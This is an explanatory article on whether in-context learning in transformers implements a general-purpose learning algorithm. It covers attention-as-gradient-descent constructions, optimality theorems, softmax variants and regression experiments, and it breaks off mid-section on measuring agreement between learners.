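# Does in-context learning implement a general-purpose learning algorithm inside transformers?

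## What is in-context learning, and what would make it a general-purpose learning algorithm?

In-context learning occurs when a neural network improves at a task because of material in its input, without any change to the network itself. Large language models, the networks behind chatbots, do this routinely. If a user types a few finished examples of some conversion and then an unfinished one, the model often completes it correctly. Researchers disagree about what happens inside the network. Some think it runs a learning algorithm in the ordinary sense, like one a statistician would run on a data set. Others think the examples mostly help the network retrieve something it already learned in training.

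Here is a prompt with an invented rule:

```
stone → tonesu
river → iverru
cloud → loudcu
table →
```

The rule moves the first letter to the end and adds a "u", so the right continuation is "abletu". Each completed line is a demonstration, and "table" is the query, the new input the model has to answer. The prompt doesn't state the rule, so the model must work out from three demonstrations how to transform a fourth word.

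Even an invented rule is rarely entirely new, though. This one resembles Pig Latin, so a model could produce "abletu" by adapting a word game it saw in training. *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (Garg, Tsipras and colleagues, 2022) uses an opening example that gives stronger reason to doubt that the model is learning a new rule: maison → house, chat → cat, chien →. The two word pairs indicate that the task is translation, but the model must already know what "chien" means. This is usually called task recognition, as opposed to task learning, where the examples supply a rule the model did not have.

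In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) introduced the term "in-context learning" along with GPT-3, an OpenAI language model. They typically gave the model 10 to 100 demonstrations per prompt. A footnote leaves open whether it learns new tasks from scratch when prompted or recognises patterns from its training.

### Weights, activations and attention

A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic. Some of the numbers in it, the weights, come from training and are the same for every input. The others, the activations, are intermediate results that the network computes from one particular input. One run from input to output is a forward pass. No weight changes while a language model reads the word-game prompt, so whatever it extracts from the three demonstrations has to sit in the activations. Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues (2025), in *Nested Learning*,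 compare language models to patients with anterograde amnesia, who keep their old memories and cannot form new lasting ones. Take the demonstrations out of the input and the rule is gone. (A model that writes out its reasoning before answering runs many forward passes, with its own text joining the input as it goes, but its weights stay put as well.)

Training usually means gradient descent. A loss function $L$ measures how wrong the network's outputs are. Its gradient gives the direction in weight space along which the loss rises fastest, and the training program moves the weights a small step the opposite way:

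$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \, \nabla L(\theta)$$

Here $\theta$ is all the weights and $\eta$ is the step size. A language model's loss measures how badly it predicted the next token (a word or piece of a word) in ordinary text.

Most research on in-context learning concerns the transformer, the architecture of most current language models. A transformer holds a vector, or list of numbers, for each position in its input and revises these vectors layer by layer. One part of each layer processes each position separately. The other part, attention, moves information between positions, so a demonstration can affect the answer to a later query only through attention.

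The calculation goes as follows. From the vector $h_i$ at position $i$, the layer computes a query vector $q_i = W_Q h_i$, a key $k_i = W_K h_i$ and a value $v_i = W_V h_i$, where the three matrices are weights. (The query vector has nothing to do with the query at the end of a prompt; the clash of names is unfortunate and by now permanent.) The layer then scores every position $j$ up to $i$ by the product $q_i \cdot k_j$. A step called softmax turns the scores into positive shares that sum to one, and the output is the corresponding mixture of values:

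$$a_i = \sum_{j \le i} \mathrm{softmax}_j(q_i \cdot k_j)\, v_j$$

Positions whose keys best match the query vector contribute most. Linear attention leaves out the softmax and uses the raw scores. Most of the exact theory assumes linear attention because it computes plain sums of products, which are easy to work with algebraically and, with suitable weights, can equal a step of gradient descent on the demonstrations.

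### What counts as a learning algorithm

Many experiments use numbers instead of words because the competing methods are then known exactly. For example, the demonstrations might be pairs $(x, y)$ with $y$ roughly equal to $wx$ for some unknown $w$, such as (1, 2) and (2, 5), and the query might be 3.

Least squares picks the $w$ that minimises $\sum_i (y_i - w x_i)^2$, which gives $w = \sum x_i y_i / \sum x_i^2 = 12/5 = 2.4$ and an answer of 7.2. Ridge regression adds a penalty $\lambda w^2$. With $\lambda = 1$, the denominator grows to 6, so $w$ drops to 2 and the answer to 6. Gradient descent on the squared error, starting from $w = 0$ with step size 0.05, reaches 1.2 after one step, 1.8 after two and 2.1 after three, halving the distance to 2.4 each time. When the inputs are vectors, the ridge solution is $w = (X^\top X + \lambda I)^{-1} X^\top y$, where the rows of $X$ are the example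 inputs and $\lambda = 0$ gives least squares.

The ridge penalty can be read as a prior, which assigns probabilities to the possible values of $w$ before any data are seen. If $w$ follows a bell curve centered on zero and the noise in the $y$ values also follows a bell curve, ridge regression with the right $\lambda$ gives exactly the Bayesian estimate. Bayesian accounts of in-context learning apply the same idea to whole tasks, using a prior over the tasks seen in training.

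All of these procedures take a set of examples and return a rule for answering new inputs, and "learning algorithm" must mean the same for a transformer. In *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?*, Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022) write $\mathcal{A}(D)$ for the rule that algorithm $\mathcal{A}$ returns on example set $D$, and $\mathcal{A}(D)(x)$ for that rule's answer to $x$. Given the two pairs above, least squares returns "multiply by 2.4". A transformer with fixed weights fits the same notation if the prompt contains $D$ followed by $x$ and the output is taken as $\mathcal{A}(D)(x)$. *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context* (2023) points out that least squares then counts as an in-context learner for linear models. Unlike least squares, the transformer's procedure can come from optimisation over many prompts, without anyone having written it. In *General-Purpose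 In-Context Learning by Meta-Learning Transformers*, Kirsch, Harrison and colleagues (2022) add the condition that predictions improve as $D$ grows, which excludes a network that ignores its demonstrations.

This definition covers only which answers a learner gives for which examples. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, remark that "learning function" might be a better name, since quite different algorithms can compute the same map. Someone who claims that a transformer implements gradient descent could mean that its answers match those of gradient descent, or that its layers also compute the same intermediate values, 1.2, 1.8 and 2.1. The second claim is much stronger, and supporting it requires evidence from the activations.

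### Four tests of generality

A network that can fit straight lines and nothing else still meets the definition. Kirsch and colleagues call a learning algorithm general-purpose if it learns on a wide range of tasks, and they had in mind data sets as unlike as handwritten digits, pictures of clothing and small colour photographs. "Wide" needs some unpacking. Four properties, each of which one can check separately, do most of the work:

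1. Improvement: error falls as the prompt gains demonstrations.
2. Novelty: the learner works on tasks absent from its training.
3. Breadth: it works across different kinds of task.
4. Invariance: its success does not depend on the scale or format of the input.

Improvement is the easiest to measure. Garg and colleagues trained a 12-layer transformer only on linear regression problems with 20-dimensional inputs. Its error was 0.02 after 20 demonstrations and 0.0006 after 40, on a scale where always answering zero scores 1. Accuracy alone would have been weaker evidence. In Kirsch and colleagues' classification, a network that is accurate from the start on its training tasks, and doesn't improve with more examples, has memorised them. A network that improves only on tasks very similar to its training tasks is identifying the task. One that is accurate from the start on unseen tasks is generalising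 without learning from the prompt. They reserve "general-purpose learning" for networks that improve with more examples on both familiar tasks and significantly different unseen ones.

Researchers can check whether a task is new to a model when they generate the training data themselves. Garg and colleagues trained their regression network on problems generated from 32 million random coefficient vectors. Choosing the best of those vectors for each new problem would still leave an error of around 0.2. The network's error fell below 0.001 with 40 demonstrations, so it cannot have been looking up stored answers. But every test problem was a linear function, like those in training, so the problems were only mildly novel. Even mild novelty is hard to establish for a language model trained on web text. *Meta-Learning Transformers to Improve In-Context Generalization* (2025) notes that the overlap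 between pretraining and test data is often difficult to quantify, and as the Pig Latin example suggests, the training text can contain close relatives of a task without containing the task itself.

Breadth raises a similar problem, because how far apart two kinds of task are depends on how one defines the families, and there is no obvious way to measure it. Garg and colleagues trained another transformer on functions computed by random two-layer neural networks, then gave it linear functions. Its error was 0.34 after 20 demonstrations, 0.05 after 50 and 0.01 after 100, whereas least squares is exact from 20 onwards. The transformer did transfer to new tasks, but they were less different from the old ones than they sound. A two-layer network of the kind they used can represent any linear function exactly, so the new tasks were a special case of the old family's form.

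The most informative failure in that paper is that the linear-regression network is not invariant to input scale. With 40 demonstrations, tripling the inputs raised its error from 0.0006 to 0.58, and shrinking them to a third raised it to 0.30. Least squares has zero error at all of these scales, but someone who tested the network only at its training scale could have mistaken it for least squares. This failure doesn't rule out a learning algorithm, because textbook algorithms can also fail when the inputs are rescaled. In the worked example above, gradient descent with a step size of 0.05 halves the distance to the solution at each step. If the inputs are tripled and the step size stays the same, it overshoots, and the distance grows by a factor of 3.5 per step. The analogous check for text is to change the format. Replacing the arrows with colons doesn't change the word rule, so a general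 learner should do about as well.

### Why no learner is best on every problem

No learner can predict well in every possible situation, as a small example from Sterkenburg and Grünwald shows. Someone gets a bowl of oatmeal on three mornings and predicts each time, from the previous mornings, whether it will be tasty. There are eight possible histories. There are 128 possible prediction rules, because a rule must fix a guess for each of seven possible pasts (the empty one, two of length one, and four of length two). Every rule is right each time in exactly one history, wrong once in three, wrong twice in another three, and wrong each time in the last. Averaged over all eight histories, every rule is therefore wrong half the time, so predicting more of the same does no better than predicting a reversal.

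This is a small-scale version of the no-free-lunch theorems, a family of results from the 1990s. According to *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011), people often use such a theorem to argue that no general-purpose algorithm exists. The argument depends on giving all histories equal weight. Sterkenburg and Grünwald object that this amounts to assuming that the past carries no information about the future, so learning would fail. A weaker claim still holds despite their criticism: every learner that works from data alone does badly in some situation where another learner does well.

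So every such learner needs an inductive bias, a preference among rules that fit the examples equally well. The three word-game demonstrations fit the rule "move the first letter to the end and add u", but they also fit "do that unless the word contains a b, in which case write fish". A model that answers "abletu" for "table" has a bias against the second rule. In a transformer, that bias has to come from the architecture and the training.

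How widely a learner with a good bias can succeed depends on which problems arise in practice. In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) argue that such a learner can succeed on a wide range of them. They measure the complexity of a data set by the length of the shortest program that outputs it. Almost all the data sets that the no free lunch theorem averages over are incompressible noise, whereas real ones compress well, and neural networks also favour compressible data. In one experiment, they reshaped tables about clicks and airline delays into images and fed them to networks designed for photographs, which still fitted the correct labels in preference to random ones. Even language models with random, untrained weights favoured simple number sequences. This is a position paper, and a learner can favour short programs in general yet fail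 on a great many particular ones. Still, the argument makes it reasonable to ask for a general-purpose learner, if "general-purpose" means able to cope with a large share of the problems people have and is treated as a matter of degree.

### Three claims under one sentence

"Transformers learn in context by gradient descent" can mean that some setting of the weights would make a transformer carry out gradient descent on its demonstrations. One can prove this by writing down such weights, as Akyürek and colleagues do for a gradient step and for an update of a ridge regression solution. They say their proofs show what size of network suffices to "implement (though not necessarily learn)" each algorithm. Training can produce the algorithm only if such weights exist, but their existence doesn't show that training will find them.

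The same sentence can also mean that a transformer learns to run the algorithm when researchers train it for that purpose. Garg and colleagues trained their networks this way, using 500,000 steps on batches of 64 synthetic prompts and no text.

Or it can mean that an ordinary language model, trained on next-token prediction over natural text, does this when given a prompt. Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2024), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, object that the literature applies evidence from the constructed and purpose-trained cases to this one. Their objection is reasonable, because a network trained only on regression prompts is tested on the same family of tasks, in the same layout of alternating inputs and answers. A language model's training text has no such uniform structure, and how that text relates to the tasks the model can later learn from examples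 is itself a research problem.

Language models are not explicitly pretrained to learn from examples in a prompt, so it is a bit of a puzzle that they can. To explain this, Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) propose in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* that the model infers a hidden concept that the examples share. However, Gan, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Black Box*, still list in-context learning among the phenomena of large language models that are difficult to unify under a single theory.

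## Can attention carry out gradient descent?

Attention can carry out gradient descent with suitable weights, and the proof takes a few lines of algebra. The construction by Akyürek and colleagues uses several layers in sequence for one gradient step. The construction in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2023) needs only one layer of linear attention. Much of the later theory keeps this second set-up and changes one assumption at a time, so the details of the construction matter.

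### One attention layer as one gradient step

The procedure to imitate starts from a linear rule $y = W_0 x$ and has $N$ demonstrations $(x_i, y_i)$. It measures error by

$$L(W) = \frac{1}{2N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \lVert W x_i - y_i \rVert^2$$

(Because of the averaging and the factor of one half, step sizes here are not comparable with those in the earlier regression example.) One gradient step of size $\eta$ changes the rule by

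$$\Delta W = -\frac{\eta}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} (W_0 x_i - y_i)\, x_i^\top$$

and so changes the prediction for a query $x_q$ by

$$\Delta W x_q = \frac{\eta}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} (y_i - W_0 x_i)\,(x_i^\top x_q)$$

In the gradient descent calculation, each demonstration contributes its error multiplied by the dot product of its input and the query. In linear attention, each position likewise contributes its value multiplied by the dot product of its key and the query vector. The two calculations match if the values are the demonstrations' errors and the keys and query vectors are the inputs without their labels.

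To arrange this, von Oswald and colleagues put each demonstration into a single vector, $e_i = (x_i, y_i)$. The query becomes $(x_q, -W_0 x_q)$, so its answer slot holds the starting prediction with the sign flipped. The weights are

$$W_K = W_Q = \begin{pmatrix} I & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_V = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ W_0 & -I \end{pmatrix}, \qquad P = \frac{\eta}{N} I$$

The projection matrix $P$ multiplies the attention output before the layer adds it to the vector already at that position. Only the demonstrations supply keys and values. Writing out the layer for any position $j$ gives

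$$\begin{pmatrix} x_j \\ y_j \end{pmatrix} + \frac{\eta}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ W_0 x_i - y_i \end{pmatrix} x_i^\top x_j = \begin{pmatrix} x_j \\ y_j - \Delta W x_j \end{pmatrix}$$

The query's answer slot becomes $-(W_0 + \Delta W) x_q$, and flipping the sign gives exactly the prediction after one gradient step.

The layer updates the data instead of storing the new rule $W_0 + \Delta W$ as a matrix. It subtracts from each demonstration's answer the amount by which the step changes the prediction for that demonstration. The old rule then has the same loss on the adjusted answers as the new rule has on the original ones, so a second layer with the same weights can take the next step.

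The demonstrations (1, 2) and (2, 4) follow the true rule $y = 2x$, so the right answer for the query 3 is 6. With a starting weight of 0 and a step size of 0.2, one gradient step moves the weight to $0.1 \times (2 \cdot 1 + 4 \cdot 2) = 1$, which predicts 3. In the attention layer, the values are −2 and −4, and the keys multiplied by the query vector give 3 and 6. The sum of the products is −30, the projection scales it to −3, and the sign flip gives the same prediction, 3.

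| | Answer slot of (1, 2) | Answer slot of (2, 4) | Answer slot of the query | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| After one layer | 1 | 2 | −3 | 3 |
| After two layers | 0.5 | 1 | −4.5 | 4.5 |

After the first layer, the demonstrations' slots hold 1 and 2, the errors of the rule $y = x$. The second layer uses those errors to halve the remaining gap.

*Learning without training* (2025) derives the same equivalence in another way. It treats each demonstration's effect as a small change to a weight matrix, and in a simplified setting these changes add up to one gradient step on all the demonstrations together. The paper presents this as an existence proof, which is also all the algebra above provides.

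### The step size is a weight

With a step size of 0.4, one layer finds the exact slope, 2, and correctly predicts 6. Getting this one prompt right doesn't show that the layer can solve regression problems in general.

If the inputs are doubled and the rule stays the same, the demonstrations become (2, 4) and (4, 8). The layer computes a slope of $0.2 \times (4 \cdot 2 + 8 \cdot 4) = 8$ and predicts 24 for the query 3. A second copy of the layer moves the slope even further from the correct value, to −16. For one-dimensional inputs and a slope that starts at zero, gradient descent reaches the exact solution in one step when the step size is one divided by the mean squared input. That is 0.4 for the original prompt and 0.1 for the doubled one. Least squares does this division for every prompt, but the attention layer always uses the 0.4 stored in $P$, which does not change after training.

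A network that learns this construction therefore learns gradient descent with a step size fitted to its training inputs, so it learns well only from prompts on roughly the same scale. Garg and colleagues found the same weakness when they rescaled the inputs to their regression network, although that network was much larger and may fail for other reasons.

### What training finds

von Oswald and colleagues tested whether training arrives at these weights. They trained one linear attention layer on random regression problems with 10-dimensional inputs, 10 demonstrations and no noise, drawing new problems at every training step. They compared it with one gradient step from zero, using a step size tuned on 10,000 problems. On 10,000 further problems, the two methods gave almost the same predictions. Both also responded almost identically to small changes in the query, so they had produced nearly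 the same linear rule.

Matching answers could still come from different calculations, so the experimenters also compared the weights. Some rescalings of the matrices leave the layer's output unchanged. Once the experimenters corrected for these, the trained matrices visibly matched the constructed ones, and a layer with the average of the two sets of weights had the same loss as either original layer.

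When the inputs came from a wider range than in training, the trained layer and the gradient step got worse by the same amount. This is arguably stronger evidence that the layer carries out gradient descent than their similar performance at the training scale, because many methods do well there but few would go wrong by the same amount outside it. Both diverged when applied repeatedly. Scaling the updates to 0.75 of their size made both reduce the loss steadily over 50 repetitions.

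The learned algorithm is weak, though. Ten noiseless demonstrations determine ten coefficients, so least squares would make no error on these problems. The best single gradient step from zero still leaves about half the squared error of always answering zero.

Deeper networks did something better than plain gradient descent. A trained two-layer network that used the same weights in both layers had a lower loss than two tuned gradient steps. von Oswald and colleagues could account for the difference by letting each layer also transform the inputs:

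$$x_j \leftarrow (I - \gamma X^\top X)\, x_j$$

where the rows of $X$ are the demonstrations' inputs and $\gamma$ is one extra number. They call gradient descent with this correction GD++. A single attention head can carry it out along with the gradient step, since the top-left block of the value matrix, empty in the basic construction, is free to act on the inputs.

The correction helps because the squared error is usually steeper in some directions than in others. A single step size has to be small enough for the steepest direction, so progress is slow in the shallow ones. Each direction's steepness is an eigenvalue $\lambda$ of $X^\top X$, and the transformation changes it to $\lambda(1 - \gamma\lambda)^2$, which reduces large eigenvalues more than small ones. With 100 demonstrations, von Oswald and colleagues report eigenvalues between 2.87 and 17.2 and a trained $\gamma$ of 0.029. With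 these values, the formula reduces the ratio of the largest eigenvalue to the smallest from 6 to about 2. They present this as a heuristic explanation, since it ignores how the eigenvalues vary from task to task.

With one $\gamma$ and one step size, GD++ matched the two-layer network almost perfectly. Matching a five-layer network with separate weights in each layer took ten such parameters. The evidence for this match is weaker because averaging the trained and constructed weights no longer worked, at least with the simple scaling correction, so the claim rests on how closely the outputs agree. That agreement also weakened far from the training range.

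### Why one step is the best a single layer can do

Theorists have since proved that the one-layer result was not an accident of the training run. In *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning*, Ahn, Cheng and colleagues (2023) asked which weights minimise the average loss of a single linear attention layer over all possible prompts. They assumed noiseless answers, inputs drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero and covariance $\Sigma$, and task coefficients drawn from a standard normal distribution.

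Under these assumptions, a layer that takes one step of preconditioned gradient descent achieves the lowest possible loss. Preconditioning replaces the single step size with a matrix $A$, so the update becomes $w \leftarrow w - A \nabla L(w)$ and different directions can have different step sizes. If the inputs have variance $\lambda_i$ along direction $i$, the best step size in that direction is

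$$a_i = \frac{1}{\frac{N+1}{N}\lambda_i + \frac{1}{N}\sum_k \lambda_k}$$

With many demonstrations this approaches $1/\lambda_i$, which evens out the steepness in all directions. With few, the second term in the denominator shrinks the steps, much as a ridge penalty would. According to the formula, the layer depends on its training data only through the variance of the inputs in each direction and the number of demonstrations per prompt. Doubling all inputs quadruples every $\lambda_i$ and should cut the steps to a quarter, but a trained layer can't adjust them.

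If the $d$ input directions all have variance 1, the best step size is $N/(N+d+1)$. The remaining error, as a fraction of the error from always answering zero, is then $(d+1)/(N+d+1)$. For 20 dimensions and 40 demonstrations, that is 0.34. The 12-layer transformer of Garg and colleagues reached 0.0006 on such problems, so it must have been doing far more than one gradient step.

Mahankali, Hashimoto and Ma (2023), in *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner*, allow for noise in the answers. Their main theorem assumes inputs and coefficients from standard bell curves, and it covers every optimal setting of the weights: any layer that minimises the loss predicts $\eta \sum_i y_i x_i^\top x_q$ for one particular positive $\eta$. (They sum the loss over demonstrations instead of averaging it, so their $\eta$ absorbs the $1/N$.)

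The proof also explains why gradient descent is the best this layer can do. Mahankali and colleagues rewrite the loss as a constant plus the average squared distance between the layer's effective coefficients and the ridge regression solution, which is the best possible answer in this setting. Training therefore pushes the layer towards ridge regression. But the ridge solution contains the inverse of a matrix built from the demonstrations, and linear attention can only add up products, so the closest it can get is one step of gradient descent.

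The theorem is weaker support for gradient descent than the paper's title suggests, because the architecture can do little else, whatever the task requires. Mahankali and colleagues also consider training prompts whose answers come from a nonlinear function, such as a neural network with random weights. Under mild symmetry assumptions, the best single layer still takes one gradient step on a linear regression loss.

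*Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context* proves that training a single linear attention layer reaches the best weights, which a theorem about those weights alone does not show. The proof assumes infinitely small training steps, unlimited prompts, and initial weights that satisfy a balance condition. The paper leaves other random starting points to future work.

The guarantees are weaker for deeper networks. Ahn and colleagues identify the best two-layer network only after forcing most entries of its matrices to zero and requiring the rest to be symmetric. For more layers, they prove that certain multi-step gradient methods correspond to critical points, where the slope of the training loss is zero or comes arbitrarily close to zero. A critical point need not be a minimum, and they show that the loss can have several critical points. In their experiments, though, three-layer linear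 networks trained with 5-dimensional inputs converged to the predicted matrices with a loss near zero.

### Putting the softmax back

The most obvious simplification is the use of linear attention. With softmax, a single head returns a weighted average of the values. In the worked example, a query of 0 makes all scores 0, so the head weights the answers 2 and 4 equally and returns 3, whereas a line through the origin would give 0. Von Oswald and colleagues found that one softmax head could not match a gradient step, but two heads came much closer by subtracting one average from the other.

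In *In-Context Linear Regression Demystified*, He, Pan and colleagues (2025) trained softmax layers with several heads from random starting weights. They found that the heads consistently divide into a positive and a negative group with scores of nearly equal size. For small scores $s_i$, softmax in a positive head gives each demonstration a share of roughly $(1 + s_i - \bar{s})/N$, where $\bar{s}$ is the average score. A negative head gives $(1 - s_i + \bar{s})/N$. Subtracting the second from the first removes the constant and leaves a quantity proportional to $s_i - \bar{s}$. This is linear in the score, as in linear attention, but the inputs count relative to their mean. He, Pan and colleagues describe the result as approximately one step of "debiased" gradient descent.

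Softmax also removes one of the dependencies on training data. The linear construction stores $1/N$ in its weights, so listing the same two demonstrations twice doubles the update without adding any information. Softmax shares sum to one at any prompt length, which prevents this doubling. In experiments by He and colleagues, softmax layers worked well on prompts longer than those in training, while linear attention performed poorly.

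Language models choose among discrete tokens, which is closer to classification than to regression. Dragutinović, Saxe and Singh (2025), in *Softmax > Linear*, study a task of this kind, in which each demonstration is a point on a sphere and belongs to the class of the nearest hidden "prototype". They show that softmax attention can take a step of kernel gradient descent. A kernel $k(x, x')$ measures the similarity of two inputs and equals the inner product of some transformed versions of them, so a linear rule on the transformed inputs can be a curved one on the originals. Starting from zero, one gradient step gives the class scores

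$$\frac{\eta}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} y_i\, k(x_i, x_q), \qquad k(x_i, x_q) = e^{-\lVert x_i - x_q \rVert^2 / 2\sigma^2}$$

where $y_i$ is a vector with a 1 for the demonstration's class and 0 elsewhere, and $\sigma$ sets how quickly similarity falls off with distance. If all inputs have length 1, the squared distance is $2 - 2x_i^\top x_q$, and the kernel becomes a constant times $e^{x_i^\top x_q/\sigma^2}$. These are the exponentials that softmax computes. Softmax then divides them by their sum, which Dragutinović and colleagues treat as part of the step size. The step is smaller when many demonstrations lie close to the query. In their experiments trained softmax layers followed this account closely and beat linear attention on the harder versions of the task, and both the kernel and the adaptive step size contributed.

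Calling this gradient descent is partly a choice of words. The step size now depends on the query, so no single update produces the rule that the layer applies to all queries. The same formula is also a weighted average of the labels of similar examples, which statisticians call kernel smoothing. Von Oswald and colleagues acknowledge that the linear construction can be read in a similar way when it starts from zero. They reply that the smoothing view comes from looking at only one layer, and that stacked layers which keep reducing the error are better described as taking gradient steps. That seems right, but the one-layer results still fit both descriptions.

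### Where the descent starts

The theorems above assume that task coefficients average zero, which makes zero a sensible starting point. If most training tasks had slopes near 1.5, a good learner would start from 1.5 instead. In the worked example with step size 0.2, one step from 1.5 gives a slope of 1.75 and a prediction of 5.25.

An attention layer can compute the correction, 0.75, from the errors of the starting rule. The remaining 4.5 is the starting prediction for the query, $1.5 \times 3$. It has to be in the query's answer slot before the layer runs, but most studies put a zero there. Every term that linear attention adds contains products of demonstration entries, so linear attention cannot exactly produce a quantity that depends only on the query.

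Xie, Yuan and colleagues (2025) examine this case in *The Initialization Determines Whether In-Context Learning Is Gradient Descent*. With $d$-dimensional inputs, adding heads lowers the best achievable loss only until there are $d+1$ heads, and in their experiments a gap remained between attention and one-step gradient descent. When they gave the layer a trainable starting guess for the query, a single head could match the gradient step again.

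They also state a theorem that, for prompts of unlimited length, a non-zero mean leaves the training loss with no non-trivial point of zero slope. This seems to conflict with the basic construction. When the inputs have unit variance, as theirs do, the average of $y_i x_i$ tends to the task's true coefficients as demonstrations accumulate. A layer with step size 1 then makes no error in the limit, whatever the mean, and a loss of zero is a minimum, where the slope is zero. The gap in short prompts does not depend on that theorem.

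Other architectures can avoid the problem. *On the Robustness of Transformers against Context Hijacking for Linear Classification* (2025) proves that a multi-layer linear transformer can carry out several gradient steps from any starting point. It credits earlier work with showing that one attention layer can take one step from a non-zero start when combined with a multilayer perceptron (MLP), the part of a transformer layer that processes each position separately. Xie, Yuan and colleagues also tested their idea on two language models, LLaMA-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, by having them rate how similar two sentences are. Putting an explicit initial guess in the prompt consistently lowered the error. But a guess could help in many ways, so this is weak evidence that the models take gradient steps.

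### Differences from a real transformer

Shen and colleagues object to carrying such results over to language models, and some of the differences are easy to examine in small cases.

In a language model, each position can receive information only from itself and earlier positions. This doesn't change the prediction with one layer, because the query comes last, but it does with two. The demonstration (1, 2) can't receive information from (2, 4), so its answer slot drops to 1.8 in the first layer instead of 1, and the final prediction is 4.74 instead of 4.5. The result is no longer two steps of gradient descent on both demonstrations, although it happens to be closer to the true answer.

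Theoretical studies also often merge the key and query matrices into one. Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning in Linear Attention*, analyse separate matrices as well, because these are closer to practice. Merging them does not change what a layer of this size can compute, but it can change how the layer learns to compute it.

Real transformers also rescale the vector at each position, a step called layer normalisation. When von Oswald and colleagues added it, the network did worse than gradient descent and resembled it less. But it handled much larger inputs better than the tuned gradient step did.

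MLPs extend the account to nonlinear tasks. If an MLP first transforms the inputs, the attention layer can take a gradient step on a linear rule for the transformed inputs. Von Oswald and colleagues tested this on sine waves of varying height and phase, with 10 points per prompt. The trained transformer produced nearly the same curves as a network whose last layer took one explicit gradient step. The MLP learned its transformation from training on sine waves, so the functions the transformer can learn in context still depend on its training tasks.

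The construction also needs each input and its answer in the same vector, but a prompt normally lists them one after the other. An earlier attention layer can copy each answer into the same vector as its input, and von Oswald and colleagues found signs of this when they trained two attention layers on alternating inputs and answers. Shortly before the loss dropped, the first layer's output became sensitive to the neighbouring position. The trained network matched one gradient step rather than two, which is consistent with the first layer copying and the second carrying out the step. The network took about ten times as long to train and worked only with softmax in the first layer.

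## Which algorithm do transformers trained on regression compute?

A single layer of linear attention can do little besides take a gradient step. A transformer with a dozen layers, softmax and MLPs could fit a line in many ways, so we can only find out by experiment which one it learns in training. On prompts like those in training, such networks make predictions very close to those of least squares, but it is much less clear how they compute them.

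### Four families of functions

Garg and colleagues trained 12-layer transformers on four families of functions with 20-dimensional inputs: linear functions, sparse linear functions with 3 non-zero coefficients, two-layer neural networks with 100 hidden units, and decision trees. Each tree checks the signs of four input coordinates in turn and returns the number stored at the leaf it reaches.

They compared each transformer with methods suited to its family. Lasso is regression with a penalty on the absolute size of the coefficients, which pushes many of them to exactly zero. Greedy tree learning builds one tree split by split, XGBoost combines many trees, and Adam is a variant of gradient descent. On the scale where always answering zero scores 1, the errors were:

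| Family | Demonstrations | Transformer | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse linear | 5 | 0.58 | Lasso 0.62 |
| Sparse linear | 10 | 0.09 | Lasso 0.08 |
| Decision trees | 100 | 0.12 | XGBoost 0.62, greedy 0.80 |
| Neural networks | 100 | 0.17 | Network trained with Adam 0.17 |

The most impressive-looking result, on trees, comes from a comparison that favours the transformer. Every tree in its training split on whether an input was above or below zero, so the transformer could learn in advance that only the signs of the inputs matter. When Garg and colleagues gave the other methods the signs directly, XGBoost's error fell to 0.31 and greedy learning's to 0.50. The rest of the gap may come from other regularities in the training trees, such as their fixed depth.

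Garg and colleagues also tested the linear-regression network on prompts unlike those in its training. It was trained only on noiseless answers, but when they added noise, its error still followed that of least squares fairly closely. The error even showed the characteristic peak near 20 demonstrations, where least squares distorts its rule to fit the noise. Ridge regression would have done better there, so the network shares a weakness of least squares. In another test, all demonstration inputs had one pattern of signs and the query had another. The network's error was 0.004 after 40 demonstrations, whereas a method that looked for similar examples would have failed.

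Changing the shape of the input distribution hurt performance more. When the variance in the $i$-th direction was proportional to $1/i^2$, the network matched least squares up to 10 demonstrations and then stopped improving. Least squares has to amplify the low-variance directions strongly, and perhaps the network had learned to amplify only as much as its training prompts required. *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context* proves a similar pattern for a single linear layer, which stays accurate when the distribution of the query changes but not when the distribution of the demonstrations' inputs does.

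### From gradient steps to least squares

Akyürek and colleagues asked which known algorithm best describes such a network. They began with two constructions built from four operations, each of which fits in one transformer layer: copying numbers between positions, multiplying, dividing, and forming weighted sums. The first construction takes a gradient step on one demonstration. The second updates an exact ridge regression solution, whose difficult part is the inverse of $X^\top X + \lambda I$. The Sherman–Morrison formula gives the new inverse when one demonstration with input $x$ joins a matrix $A$ whose inverse is already available:

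$$(A + xx^\top)^{-1} = A^{-1} - \frac{A^{-1}xx^\top A^{-1}}{1 + x^\top A^{-1}x}$$

With the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 5) and a penalty of 1, the inverse starts at 1. The first input changes it to $1 - \frac{1}{2} = \frac{1}{2}$ and the second to $\frac{1}{2} - \frac{1}{3} = \frac{1}{6}$. Multiplying by $\sum x_i y_i = 12$ gives a slope of 2, the ridge solution. The formula needs only a division by a number, which a transformer layer can do. But the network has to store a $d \times d$ matrix, so the size of its vectors must grow with $d^2$, whereas the gradient step only needs them to grow with $d$. Each additional demonstration also needs its own group of layers.

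The trained networks received prompts of 40 pairs with 8-dimensional inputs, and the best network had 16 layers. Akyürek and colleagues measured agreement between two learners in two ways. The squared prediction difference is the average of $(\mathcal{A}_1(D)(x') - \mathcal{A}_2(D)(x'))^2$ over example sets $D$ and new inputs $x'$. The implicit linear weight difference compares the learners' coefficients. A transformer outputs no coefficients, so they fitted a linear rule to its predictions on many new inputs, given the same example set.

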